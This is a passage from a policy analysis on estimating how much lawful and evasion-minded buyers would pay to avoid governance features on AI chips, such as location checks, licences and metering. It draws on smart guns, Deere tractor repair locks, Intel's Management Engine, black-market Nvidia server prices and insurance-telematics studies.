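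For AI chips, the assessor should therefore estimate buyers' aversion to a governance feature separately from their fear that it will lead to more burdensome ones. Suppose a location check costs a bank $50 a chip, while full workload metering would cost it $3,000. If the bank thinks that buying a governed chip adds 10 percentage points to the chance of having to accept metering on it, the added risk has an expected cost of $300, six times the cost of the check itself.

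The fear that controls will be added after purchase makes more sense for chips than it did for guns. Nobody can add remote control to a Biofire pistol after selling it, but a chip maker may be able to turn a location check into a usage meter with a software update. Bill Foster's plans for operator licences and Nvidia's move from optional to compulsory Fleet Intelligence give buyers some reason to expect this. A contract that rules out later additions could reduce buyers' aversion more than a cheaper location check would.

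An assessor should also look for a trigger like New Jersey's. The March text of the Chip Security Act contains a mild one, because it requires verification by techniques feasible at the time. A chip maker that proves a stricter check works may thereby make it compulsory. That could explain why Nvidia, by Foster's account, was more positive about tracking in private than its trade association was in public, though the industry may simply have wanted to avoid the cost.

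### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

Customers who refused smart guns could choose from thousands of ordinary models, usually for less money, and those who refused Clipper phones could keep using normal ones. Most buyers of advanced AI chips have no such alternative, because ungoverned chips of similar quality are scarce. A rule covering every Nvidia chip sold abroad should therefore drive away far fewer buyers than Clipper or smart guns did.

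Guns also last much longer than chips. If handguns last 50 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, a rule covering every new handgun would apply to only 4% of handguns in use after two years. If AI chips last four years, the same rule would apply to half of them by then, or more if the total number of chips is growing. A buyer who wants to avoid governed chips can't rely on old ones for long without falling behind.

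The near-total rejection of Clipper and smart guns is more relevant to a voluntary scheme in which a chip maker sells both governed and ungoverned chips at the same price. An assessor forecasting uptake of such a scheme should start with a very low estimate, then raise it if governed chips come with a benefit such as faster export approval.

Politics also made gun owners unusually hard to win over. Many Americans see owning a gun as part of who they are, and some were willing to punish a dealer for selling smart guns they never intended to buy. A bank in Malaysia is unlikely to threaten another company for accepting a location check on its chips. Governments that treat buying domestic chips as a patriotic duty are more like those gun owners, and making a governance feature cheaper or less intrusive may do little to persuade them.

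## Old tractors and disabled Intel subsystems: what lawful buyers did to avoid vendor control

Farmers who need a new tractor and companies that need laptops have less choice than gun owners, because manufacturers control software on the leading models. Some farmers and laptop buyers avoided that software anyway, and what they paid is useful evidence for a forecast.

Neither product is governed in the strict sense, because no authority uses the software to check on the owner. But buyers objected to someone else controlling part of a machine they had paid for, and lawful buyers who are averse to governed AI chips make the same complaint about them.

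### How a software lock ties a farmer to the dealer

A modern tractor has electronic controllers that record faults, and a mechanic often needs the manufacturer's software to read those faults. Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, kept its fully working repair software for authorised dealers, according to *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A farmer with decades of experience fixing tractors could therefore be stuck in a field, waiting for a dealer's truck and paying up to $150 an hour for labour, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *For tech-weary Midwest farmers, 40-year-old tractors now a hot commodity* (2020).

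Waiting for the dealer can cost a farmer far more than the repair. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 acres of corn left to harvest, worth $600 an acre, and bad weather ruins 2% of it during a three-day wait. The farmer loses $12,000 of corn, while the dealer charges $600 for four hours of labour. In February the same wait might cost nothing. Similarly, a lapsed licence on an AI chip would cost little in a quiet week and a great deal in the middle of a training run.

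The software also has benefits. It can warn the dealer that a part is about to fail, so the dealer can contact the farmer before the tractor breaks down.

### What old tractors sell for

Well-kept old tractors fetch high prices at auction. The table gives the hours each tractor had already worked.

| Tractor | Date of sale | Approximate age | Hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 Case IH 7140 | April 2017 | 27 years | 2,972 | $71,000 |
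| 1978 John Deere 4040 | July 2018 | 40 years | 4,671 | $30,000 |
| 1980 John Deere 4440 | April 2019 | 39 years | 2,147 | $43,500 |
| 1979 John Deere 4640 | August 2019 | 40 years | 826 | $61,000 |
| 2003 John Deere 8420 | July 2021 | 18 years | 1,760 | $167,000 |

The Star Tribune reported the two 2019 sales. The others come from Machinery Pete's *CaseIH 7140 Tractor on Minnesota Auction Sold for 2nd Highest Price Ever* (2017), AgWeb's *John Deere 4040 and 4440 Tractors Sold High on MN Auctions Today* (2018) and AgWeb's *Machinery Pete* column on the 2021 sale. All three report unusually high prices, so the table is weak evidence of what an average old tractor is worth.

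A new tractor cost upwards of $150,000 in 2019, so the farmer who paid $61,000 for a 40-year-old machine saved a lot of money. The purchase would show a willingness to pay to avoid the software only if the farmer had turned down an equally good newer tractor at the same price or less.

Much of the high price reflects unused working life. Kris Folland, who farms 2,000 acres in Minnesota, paid $18,000 for a 1979 John Deere 4440 that had run for 9,000 hours. These tractors typically last 12,000 to 15,000 hours. If both tractors last 13,500 hours, the midpoint of that range, Folland paid $4.00 for each remaining hour, and the buyer of the $43,500 tractor of the same model paid $3.83. Two sales are too few to be conclusive, but these show no sign that buyers paid extra for anything except remaining hours.

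Newer machines set records too. A 2013 New Holland with 1,226 hours sold for $152,000, according to AgWeb's *Why Farmers are Flocking to Auctions for Low-Hour Equipment Deals*. But a 1996 Case IH with 17,528 hours sold for $24,750, the highest auction price recorded for that model, according to AgWeb's *Machinery Pete* column on vintage equipment. Low hours can't explain that price, so some farmers seem to value a simple machine for its own sake.

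### Other reasons to buy an old tractor

Farmers were already paying record prices for used tractors when MPR News' *Old farm machinery harvesting high prices* (2013) reported that some simply didn't want to spend $100,000 or more on a new one. Low crop prices and tariffs have since given farmers more reason to look for bargains.

Some buyers also choose old tractors to avoid emission equipment. AgWeb's *Bargain Hunters* describes crowds gathering to bid on "pre-DEF" tractors, made before engines needed diesel exhaust fluid to reduce pollution. Many tractors from the 2000s need no exhaust fluid but do have electronic controls, so the record auction price for the 2003 John Deere fits a dislike of emission equipment better than a dislike of software.

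Old tractors are also cheap to keep running. A new engine or transmission costs $10,000 to $15,000 and can add 10 or 15 years of use. That would attract farmers even if Deere gave its repair software away.

Folland fitted his 1979 tractor with satellite-guided steering, so he evidently doesn't mind electronics. He likes that he can repair the machine without a computer. Similarly, an AI company might run monitoring software on every server it owns and still refuse a feature that makes it wait for somebody else's permission.

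### What farmers won in court

Most farmers who disliked the lock kept their Deere machines and complained. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a class action and to make digital repair tools available for ten years, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). The settlement included no finding of wrongdoing. After legal fees, more than 200,000 farmers would share about $79 million, or roughly $395 each. Willie Cade, a right-to-repair campaigner, told 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* that each farmer's share was less than one dealer visit costs a typical 500-acre farm.

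The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer-protection agency, got better terms from Deere in a settlement on 8 July 2026. The FTC and five states had sued Deere, accusing it of illegally restricting repairs, and Deere had called the lawsuit baseless (Raza, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, 2026). The settlement gives farmers and independent repair shops the same repair resources as authorised dealers for ten years, and forbids dealers to retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. But Deere doesn't have to share a new tool until more than half of its dealers have it (Insurance Journal, *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions*, 2026), so a dealer could have the only working tool for a new model for a while.

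The settlement needs a judge's approval, and the FTC's case page lists the matter as pending. Six states had repair laws in force by January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026), but those laws mostly cover consumer electronics, and not all of them help with tractors.

A forecast should count these farmers as buyers who stayed. The online auctioneer BigIron sold 27 John Deere 4440s in 2019, while the class action covered more than 200,000 people. One auctioneer's sales of one model greatly understate the trade in old tractors, but the gap still suggests that forecasters shouldn't treat every angry customer as a lost one. Similarly, a Malaysian bank might sue over a governance feature, or lobby against it for ten years, while still running governed chips.

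### Intel's Management Engine and the hidden setting

The Management Engine is a small computer inside Intel's chipsets, the chips that connect a PC's processor to its other parts. Intel has put one in almost every chipset since 2008. The engine has its own processor and operating system, and it can run while the PC is switched off. A company's IT staff can use it to update thousands of machines without visiting each one. The engine also helps start the main processor, so nobody can remove it completely.

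The engine can reach almost all the data on the computer. *Intel's "Management Engine"* (2017), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes two staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who describe the engine's code as "secret, signed, and tightly controlled by Intel". Outsiders therefore can't easily check the code, and owners can't replace it with their own. The worry became more concrete in 2017, when a remote-management feature based on the engine turned out to have a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

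That August, three researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies found a way to switch off most of the engine. In configuration files from software that Intel supplies to motherboard makers, one setting had a comment mentioning "High Assurance Platform", which they traced through a web search to a National Security Agency (NSA) programme. With the setting on, the engine started the computer as usual and then stopped responding to commands, according to Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*.

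Intel confirmed the connection. It said it had made the change for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the government programme, and that it did not officially support the setting.

This is good evidence that someone working with the American government wanted a computer without an active Management Engine, but not that the engine contains a backdoor. Positive Technologies thought the purpose was to reduce the risk of leaks, which is a normal concern for an agency with secrets.

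### What sellers charged to disable it

Purism, a small American company that sells privacy-focused computers, announced in October 2017 that all its current laptops would come with Intel's Management Engine disabled. Owners of recent older models could disable it with a software update. Purism (2017) described the disabling as complete and verifiable. System76, which sells Linux computers, planned to disable the engine through automatic updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Computer Vendor System76 To Disable Intel ME Firmware*. It now disables the engine on laptops where doing so doesn't break anything.

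In December 2017 shoppers noticed that Dell's website offered to disable the Intel Management Engine on certain business computers for about $20 extra. HEXUS gave a range of $17 to $30, depending on the model. Dell told PC Perspective (2017) that it had offered the option for years to a "select number of customers" who asked for it, and had put it online by mistake. The option was still available on an enterprise laptop in January 2020, according to Hackaday's *Factory Laptop With IME Disabled* (2020).

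"Disabled" overstates what any of these buyers got. In *Hardware vendors offering systems with Intel ME disabled*, a 2017 mailing-list discussion, a developer pointed out that part of the Management Engine still runs and argued that it remains a serious security threat. For that reason, the most worried buyers may not have bought these systems.

None of the three companies appears to have published how many people chose a disabled engine, but Purism's revenue gives a rough upper limit on how many laptops it sold. Purism took in $8 million in 2022, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Purism Crowdfunding Launched*. If all of that had come from laptops at the 2017 starting price of $1,399, it would have sold about 5,700. Purism also sells phones, so the real number was probably lower.

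Dell's $20 surcharge, 2% of the price of a $1,000 laptop, doesn't measure how much buyers valued disabling the engine, since a customer who would have paid $500 for it also paid $20. It also excludes the value of the remote management they gave up. If that function would have saved a company one $100 technician's visit per laptop, disabling the engine cost $120 per laptop. Low sales would be weak evidence that buyers were happy with the engine. A company that kept it may have found it useful, or may never have heard of the option, which Dell didn't intend to advertise.

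### China's complaints and its office computers

In October 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, an officially approved industry body, called for a security review of Intel's products. It alleged that the Management Engine was a backdoor and, according to Lyons, that Intel had put it in almost all its processors since 2008 as part of an NSA defence system. The association emphasised the hidden setting, arguing that the NSA had protected itself and left everyone else exposed.

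The rest of the complaint had less to do with hidden control. It covered crashing desktop processors, Intel's position on Xinjiang and how Intel's financial reports referred to Taiwan (Geopolitechs, 2024, *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products*). Counting the whole statement as aversion to the Management Engine would therefore mean counting a trade dispute as well.

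The Chinese government had started to move away from Intel before the association complained. Fortune (2024) reported that guidelines published on 26 December 2023 directed government departments to use "safe and reliable" processors, and that the approved list contained only Chinese suppliers. AMD, Intel's American competitor, was also missing, so a buyer couldn't comply by choosing an American computer without Intel's engine. The same mixture of security fears and support for Chinese chips made the H20 dispute hard to interpret.

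The switch to Chinese processors took longer than one would expect from the rule. When the central offices of the Communist Party and the National People's Congress bought laptops in 2025, four of the 16 lots were still for computers with Intel or AMD processors. In September 2026 all ten lots went to computers with Chinese processors, with maximum prices of 6,995 to 8,599 yuan (roughly $1,000 to $1,300), according to 中华网's *近年来首次！中直机关笔记本采购清一色国产芯片* (2026). Two of the 2025 lots failed because too few suppliers qualified, while none failed in 2026. Better supply probably helped complete the switch, though the article doesn't give a reason for it.

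Other Chinese customers were instead signing longer supply deals with Intel and AMD for server processors in July 2026, as prices rose, according to AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the talks. Those buyers had heard the same warnings about backdoors but were more worried about running out of processors.

### Who pays and who only complains

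Farmers had a more urgent grievance because they could lose part of a crop that week if a tractor locked. A laptop owner who distrusts the Management Engine fears a break-in that may never happen and that he might not notice. This probably explains why repair locks led to lawsuits and state laws, while the engine led mostly to angry articles and a few small product lines. Still, neither market is a clear example of private buyers paying a large premium to avoid the maker's control.

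Governments behaved differently. An American programme obtained a setting that ordinary customers didn't know existed, and Chinese offices gave up foreign processors. A state can order all its offices to switch at once, and can spend public money on an inferior product if it thinks its secrets are at risk.

Lawful private buyers of AI chips might move an estimated 1% of their computing power (range 0.2% to 5%) to ungoverned chips costing 2% more if the governed chips had a location check. They might move an estimated 10% (range 3% to 30%) if the governed chips needed a licence that could stop work at a critical moment. These starting estimates are judgements that exclude governments and assume an equally good ungoverned chip is available, which is rarely true today.

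### When a government exempts itself

To a foreign customer, the High Assurance Platform setting looks worse than Clipper. The American government bought Clipper phones for its own calls, whereas the setting suggests that American officials wanted protection from a subsystem that everyone else had to accept.

An exemption can have an innocent explanation. The Chip Security Act leaves out chips that American buyers install in the United States because it is an export law, and checking the location of those chips would do little to stop smuggling. It would be different if Congress exempted the American military's chips overseas on the grounds that revealing their locations would be dangerous. Malaysia's defence ministry could make the same argument about its own chips, and the bill's sponsors would have trouble replying that revealing locations is harmless.

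Losing that argument could do a lot of damage. If a foreign government puts the yearly chance of a very disruptive shutdown at 1%, its expected loss over four years is 39% of the hardware price. If it then learns that American agencies can buy the same chip without the disabling feature, and raises its estimate to 2%, the expected loss rises to 78%. The government would now pay twice as much to avoid the same feature. The sponsors could limit the damage by offering the exemption to any trusted buyer with the same security problem, but this would lower coverage.

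Exemptions can also spread. Purism drew on the Positive Technologies discovery to disable the Management Engine, and within two months of that discovery it was selling laptops with the engine disabled. If an exempt AI chip differs from a governed one only by a firmware setting, a smuggler who learns to change it can turn any governed chip into an ungoverned one. A signed exemption that works on just one named chip would be much harder to copy, but someone could still steal that chip.

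## How to estimate what buyers would pay to avoid a feature

Dell charged about $20 to disable Intel's Management Engine, but that price didn't show how much its customers would have been willing to pay. An assessor can estimate what buyers would pay to avoid a feature on an AI chip in five ways. The first is to compare market prices, which are easy to collect, and the second is to run a regression that controls for other differences between chips. Both methods need governed and ungoverned chips to be on sale. Until they are, the assessor can ask buyers to choose between hypothetical chips, or count how many accept monitoring when it is voluntary. The fifth method usually gives the best evidence, but the assessor has to wait until a feature appears on some chips before others.

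### Market premiums

The assessor needs prices for the same model of chip with and without the feature, delivered in the same month to the same country. If the governed chip costs $30,000 and the ungoverned one $31,500, the ungoverned premium is $1,500, or 5%. Anyone who buys the ungoverned chip would pay at least $1,500 to avoid the feature, and anyone who had the choice and bought the governed one would not. One premium isn't enough to calculate the average amount buyers would pay to avoid it.

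The premium also depends on how many ungoverned chips are on sale, so it can be tiny even when some buyers would pay a lot to avoid the feature. Suppose averse buyers want 1,000 ungoverned chips and would pay $10,000 extra for each. If 5,000 are on sale, most have to go to buyers who don't care about the feature, so the premium will be close to zero. If only 500 are on sale, it could approach $10,000.

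Advanced chips rarely come in two versions that differ only in a governance feature, so forecasters may be tempted to use the price of smuggled chips instead.

### What the black-market price measures

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The American price rose from about $500,000 to $550,000 over the same period. By June the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which cited the Financial Times. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, found much higher quotes in September and October.

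The newest figures are even higher. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported prices of up to $3.4 million in late November. On 3 December, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, reported a price of $3 million, but resellers in Shenzhen said the B300 had sold out.

The table uses an American price of $550,000 from April onwards.

| Date | Price in China | Premium over the American price |
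|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | 14% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 82% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 100% |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 310% |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 360% |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 520% |
| 3 December 2026 | $3 million | 450% |

The premium rose from 14% to 82% in a few months as the chip became harder to get. Reuters' sources blamed the crackdown that followed the Supermicro prosecution in March, along with strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Dislike of a governance feature can't explain the rise. The chip didn't change in that time, and the servers in Shenzhen and the United States contain the same one, so anything buyers dislike about it should lower both prices.

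Servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, also tripled in price, from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June. B300 prices doubled over the same months, so a general chip shortage is a simpler explanation for both increases than buyers seeking chips too old for Nvidia's newest checks.

Rents support the same conclusion. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $27,000. Four years at that rate would bring in $1.3 million. Subtracting $280,000 for running costs, at $1 per chip-hour, leaves $1.02 million, almost exactly the server's purchase price in April. Buyers therefore paid about what the computing power could earn after running costs, assuming rents stayed at their peak.

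The premium is a rough measure even of scarcity. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, gives an American price of about $400,000 for Nvidia's own version of the server, which would make the June premium 175%. Tax could also explain nearly all of the 14% premium in late 2025, if that price included the 13% value-added tax on ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong.

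Delivery dates also distort the comparison. Stan reported in November that new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, while a Shenzhen dealer is supposed to have the server ready. At the November rental rate, a server that arrives 26 to 40 weeks sooner earns its owner an extra $220,000 to $330,000 after running costs.

A quoted price also doesn't show that anyone bought at that price. 财经杂志 followed a middleman who spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a deal. One evening he waited at a hotel with 40 or 50 other people for someone said to own B300s, and everybody he asked was another middleman. Orders for later delivery were also far cheaper than servers supposedly in stock, at 10.3 million yuan on 8 September. Part of that discount compensates buyers for the risk that the seller backs out. A seller who has agreed to a price of 7 million yuan and then sees the market reach 13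 million can pay a 30% penalty, sell to somebody else and still make 3.9 million yuan more.

Black-market prices give a lower bound for some buyers. If a Chinese company did pay $1 million for a server in April, the server was worth at least that much to it. If a licence would have made an otherwise identical $550,000 server useless in China, the company would have paid at least $450,000 extra for one without the licence, or about $56,000 a chip. This bound applies only to barred buyers, completed sales, and features that stop the chip from working. A company in Shanghai would pay much less to avoid a location check it can safely ignore, and the price of smuggled servers can't be used to estimate what a bank in Malaysia would pay.

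### Regression of prices on features

Two chips on sale usually differ in several ways at once. A regression estimates how much of the price difference goes with each one, using a formula such as:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(speed) + *c* × ln(memory) + *d* × governed + controls

Here "governed" is 1 for a chip with the feature and 0 for one without it, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The controls are the chip's age, country, seller, warranty, delivery date and month of sale. If *d* is −0.02, governed chips sell for about 2% less than similar ungoverned ones, or about $600 less on a $30,000 chip.

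The data should be completed sales with serial numbers, or at least exact models. Rental prices are easier to find but very noisy. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, 51% above the $7.19 listed by Liquid Compute's index four days earlier. By EconoTimes' figures, the B300's premium over the older B200 also fell from about 27% to 14% in one week, though no governance feature had changed.

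A small effect could easily go undetected in data like these. Suppose prices still vary by 20% (one standard deviation) after the controls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% discount, the assessor would need about 1,600 sales of governed chips and as many of ungoverned ones. Detecting a 10% discount would take only about 63 of each.

The sample has to include governed and ungoverned chips of the same generation. Nvidia's check that a chip is genuine works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper. If every governed chip in the data is a Blackwell and every ungoverned one is a Hopper, the regression can't separate buyers' dislike of the check from their preference for a faster chip, however much data there is.

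An estimate is suspect if it changes a lot when the assessor adds or removes one control variable. It is also suspect if it shows buyers paying extra *for* the feature, since that probably means governed chips come with better support. Even an estimate without these problems has the same limit as a simple market premium, because it reflects buyers at the margin and can miss a small group who would pay far more to avoid the feature.

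### A choice experiment for AI chips

A choice experiment can test a feature that nobody has built. Researchers show buyers pairs of imaginary chips, ask which they would buy, and work out from many answers how much each difference matters. This design would suit a forecast of governance features:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Price per chip | $27,000, $30,000, $33,000, $40,000 |
| Speed | Same as the buyer's current chips, 50% faster, twice as fast |
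| Delivery | 1 month, 6 months, 12 months |
| Governance feature | None, location check, 90-day licence, one-year licence, yearly usage total, hourly usage log |
| Who runs the feature | Independent auditor, chip maker, American agency |
| Later additions | Contract forbids them, contract allows them |

Delivery time belongs in the list because some buyers would accept tracking in return for faster export approval. The last row separates dislike of the feature from fear of what may follow it. Who runs the feature matters because people care what happens to their data next. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an online experiment in which people shared real psychometric data for money. They were less willing to share, and asked for more money, when the researcher pointed out that the recipient could profit by reselling the data.

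These levels allow more than 1,000 different chips, so each company would see only ten pairs, with the option of buying neither. A rule of thumb for such surveys gives a sample size of 150 respondents, which is 500 times the largest number of levels for any one attribute (six), divided by the number of chips each respondent sees (20). The assessor should recruit that many in each group that needs its own estimate, such as confidentiality buyers, neoclouds and government bodies. There are too few frontier developers for a survey, so the assessor should interview them instead.

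The procurement manager knows the company's budget and suppliers, but the head of security can often veto a purchase, so the two should answer together. The assessor should then weight each answer by how much computing power the company buys, so that a clinic with 20 chips doesn't count as much as a neocloud with 20,000.

**Turning answers into money.** The usual model gives each chip a score:

score = β<sub>price</sub> × price + β<sub>feature</sub> × feature + terms for the other attributes

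The bigger the difference between two chips' scores, the more likely a buyer is to choose the chip with the higher score. A feature's value to the buyer in money is −β<sub>feature</sub>/β<sub>price</sub>, the feature coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed. Suppose an extra $1,000 lowers the score by 0.20 and a location check lowers it by 0.10. The check's value is then −(−0.10)/(−0.20) = −0.5 thousand dollars, so the buyer would pay up to $500 to avoid it. If a 90-day licence lowers the score by 1.0, the buyer would pay up to $5,000 to avoid it.

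Dividing by the price coefficient can inflate the estimate. If respondents largely ignore a hypothetical price and the coefficient is only −0.02, they appear willing to pay $5,000 to avoid the same location check. An assessor who sees a price coefficient near zero should distrust every dollar figure in the study. Each survey should also include one pair in which the second chip is worse in every respect, to catch respondents who click at random.

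The average can mislead even when the coefficients are sound. Suppose 90% of buyers would pay nothing to avoid a feature and 10% would pay $5,000. The average is $500, so a forecaster who applied it to every buyer would predict that nobody switches to a chip without the feature if that chip costs $2,000 more, when 10% would. The model should therefore let the feature coefficient vary between buyers (a "mixed logit"), and the assessor should report the whole distribution of what buyers would pay.

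The wording of the questions can change the answers substantially. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2024), people put a price on their Facebook data. Valuations were 37% lower when the researchers used a price range of $0–50 instead of $50–100, and 22% lower when sharing was the default and people had to opt out. A chip survey should randomly split its sample in half and give each half a different price range. If the two halves' valuations differ by a third, the published range has to be at least that wide.

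Survey respondents don't have to spend money on the products they say they would buy, which is one reason so many more Americans told researchers they would buy a smart gun than have apparently bought one. A chip seller could get more honest answers by promising some respondents a real discount on one of the chips they chose. Lawful buyers who dislike governance features also have a reason to exaggerate their dislike if they think a regulator will see the results.

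### Why evasion-minded buyers won't answer truthfully

A company that plans to send its chips to China has nothing to gain from saying in a survey that it would pay $50,000 to avoid a location check, and the answer could draw attention to it. It will probably copy the answers of an ordinary cloud company or complain loudly about privacy in the hope of getting the feature dropped, and in both cases its answers will look like a lawful buyer's.

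*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* distinguishes two reasons for disliking monitoring. People can dislike it in itself, even if their behaviour is harmless, or because the data would reveal something that costs them money. Its example of the second is a risky driver who avoids an insurer's tracker. A choice experiment can measure the first motive fairly well, but a buyer with the second will hide it for the same reason he dislikes the monitoring.

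Promising survey respondents anonymity makes their answers only a little more reliable. An anonymous smuggler risks less by telling the truth, but still wants the feature to fail, which is a reason to lie. Many buyers who want to evade the rules would never receive the survey, because they buy through middlemen or set up a company for one purchase.

For these buyers, the assessor should base the estimate on what they stand to gain and what alternatives they have. Completed black-market purchases give a lower bound on what they would pay to avoid features that stop the chip from working. The cost of renting chips abroad for four years gives a rough upper bound of about $217,000 per chip, or $1.7 million for an eight-chip server.

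Black-market quotes passed that ceiling in September. The remaining customers may have been unable to rent abroad or afraid of losing that option soon, or the quotes may have led to few sales. The ceiling is rising for Chinese companies as the new remote-access rule cuts off their rentals, so an estimate from last spring is already too low.

### What drivers wanted in return for being monitored

Voluntary monitoring shows what people do when the choice is real. The best study of this kind, *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021), uses car insurance data from a large American insurer, covering more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

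The insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking. Drivers who accepted got an immediate discount, 4.6% on average in the main sample, and could earn a further discount when they renewed. Jin and Vasserman also had prices from the insurer's main competitors, so they knew what each driver could have paid elsewhere.

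Only 15.3% of eligible drivers finished the programme in the three states that the researchers used to estimate demand. Across the whole programme, 27% of those who started dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Enrolment figures for a chip scheme could likewise overstate how many operators stay, so the assessor should count those still reporting a year later.

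The estimated cost of being monitored was $93 for the average driver, or 12% of a year's premium. For half of drivers it was between $80 and $105. Few accepted because the discounts were worth only about $44 in total, less than half of the $93. The average driver paid $380 for six months of liability cover, so the 4.6% discount was worth about $17. The renewal discount averaged about 7% for those who finished monitoring, worth another $27 over the next six months.

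Jin and Vasserman inferred the $93 from drivers' choices rather than asking them for a figure. They first estimated what monitoring was worth to each driver in discounts and accident risk, then found the extra cost that best explained how many drivers refused. They could separate this cost from other influences because the insurer changed its discounts over time and introduced the programme in different states on different dates. The figure combines privacy concerns, hassle, the effort of careful driving and any misunderstanding of the offer.

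Safer drivers were more likely to join the monitoring program. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the drivers who finished it would have been about 21% less risky than the others even without the device. Safe drivers joined partly because they expected bigger discounts, but they also minded being monitored less. This suited the insurer, which wanted to find safe drivers, but the same pattern would be a problem for a chip regulator, which wants to watch dangerous buyers.

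Most drivers who refused monitoring were not hiding bad driving, though. The average cost of $93 also kept many careful drivers out, so the unmonitored group did not consist only of the worst risks. A regulator that treats every company outside a voluntary scheme as a suspect would likewise make many false accusations.

Drivers had about 30% fewer claims while the monitoring device was running. This estimate comes from comparing the same people during and after monitoring, with unmonitored drivers as a control group. The improvement accounted for 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest came from existing differences between the groups. Metering might also make companies behave better, but a company can move a forbidden job to another cluster more easily than most drivers can switch cars.

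The method and the pattern of who joined are more useful to an assessor than the 12% figure. That figure is a share of an insurance premium that individuals paid to one company. A bank buying servers is in a different position, so an assessor should not apply the 12% to chips.

### Using voluntary offers for chips

A chip maker could repeat the study by offering randomly chosen customers different discounts for accepting a meter. Suppose these are the results:

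| Discount per chip | Share of computing power whose owners accept |
|---|---|
| $0 | 15% |
| $300 | 40% |
| $1,000 | 70% |
| $3,000 | 90% |

Owners of 30% of the computing power would want between $300 and $1,000 to accept the meter, and owners of 10% would want more than $3,000. These figures already subtract the value of anything useful the meter does for its owner. Unlike the black-market price, they directly show how much aversion varies among owners.

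Some customers will decline the meter only out of inertia. Jin and Vasserman found that the average driver gave up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer, so people will pass up a good deal for reasons unrelated to privacy. A chip maker could test for this by turning the meter on by default for half of its customers and off by default for the other half, and letting both groups change the setting. If 60% of the first group keep it on but only 25% of the second group turn it on, habit or inattention probably explains nearly half of the non-participation in the second group.

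Fleet Intelligence provides much less evidence. Nvidia hasn't reported how many operators turned it down, and the software was always free, so we can't compare take-up at different discounts. Insurers now offer bigger discounts than the one in the study did. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* found that nine of the ten largest American insurers offer tracking, typically with 10% or 15% off at sign-up. Competition may explain the bigger discounts, but they still suggest that a chip maker who wants wide take-up should expect to pay for it.

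### When a feature reaches some chips first

The strongest evidence would come from a feature that is added to some chips before others that are otherwise identical. The assessor compares the price change for the governed chips with the change for the ungoverned ones, which cancels out anything that affects both prices equally. Suppose both rent for $3.00 an hour before the feature is added, and afterward governed chips rent for $2.85 and ungoverned ones for $3.03. The governed price fell by 15 cents and the ungoverned price rose by 3 cents, so the feature created a gap of 18 cents, or 6% of the original price. Over four years of continuous use, that is about $6,300 a chip.

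Price comparisons can easily mistake the effect of another rule for what buyers would pay to avoid a feature. In November 2026, Nvidia required Fleet Intelligence in Southeast Asia early in the month and for all neoclouds outside the United States at the end of it, but not for American ones. The remote-access rule took effect between those dates, so comparing rents inside and outside the United States would not isolate the effect of Fleet Intelligence. 方 reported that B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, while American rents had fallen by about 7% since October. That gap of some 17 percentage points for the same chip came from a change in who could rent where.

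The reasons sellers give can help separate the causes. Jack Duhamel, president of the chip marketplace GPU Mart, said that the rule had directly caused a surge of GPUs for sale and that one seller had cited it as the reason, according to Stan. If operators had been selling because of Fleet Intelligence, some of them would probably have said so.

The assessor should trust a comparison only if the two prices moved together for several months before the feature was introduced. If they were already drifting apart, either something other than the feature was affecting them or buyers had started reacting to the proposal, as China did with the H20. The assessor should also check who chose which chips got the feature first. If a chip maker started with its riskiest customers, the comparison will measure only those customers' aversion.

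The Chip Security Act could provide a better test. If it becomes law this month with its March timetable, the Commerce Department will have until about December 2027 to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Identical chips exported before and after the requirement takes effect would differ mainly in the mechanism. However, the March text also covers transfers within a foreign country, so reselling an older chip could bring it under the rule and spoil the comparison. Comparing rents for older and newer chips in the same city would be safer than comparing resale prices, though rents would reflect tenants' dislike of the mechanism more than owners'. It would help to start collecting prices now.

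### Which estimate to use for which buyer

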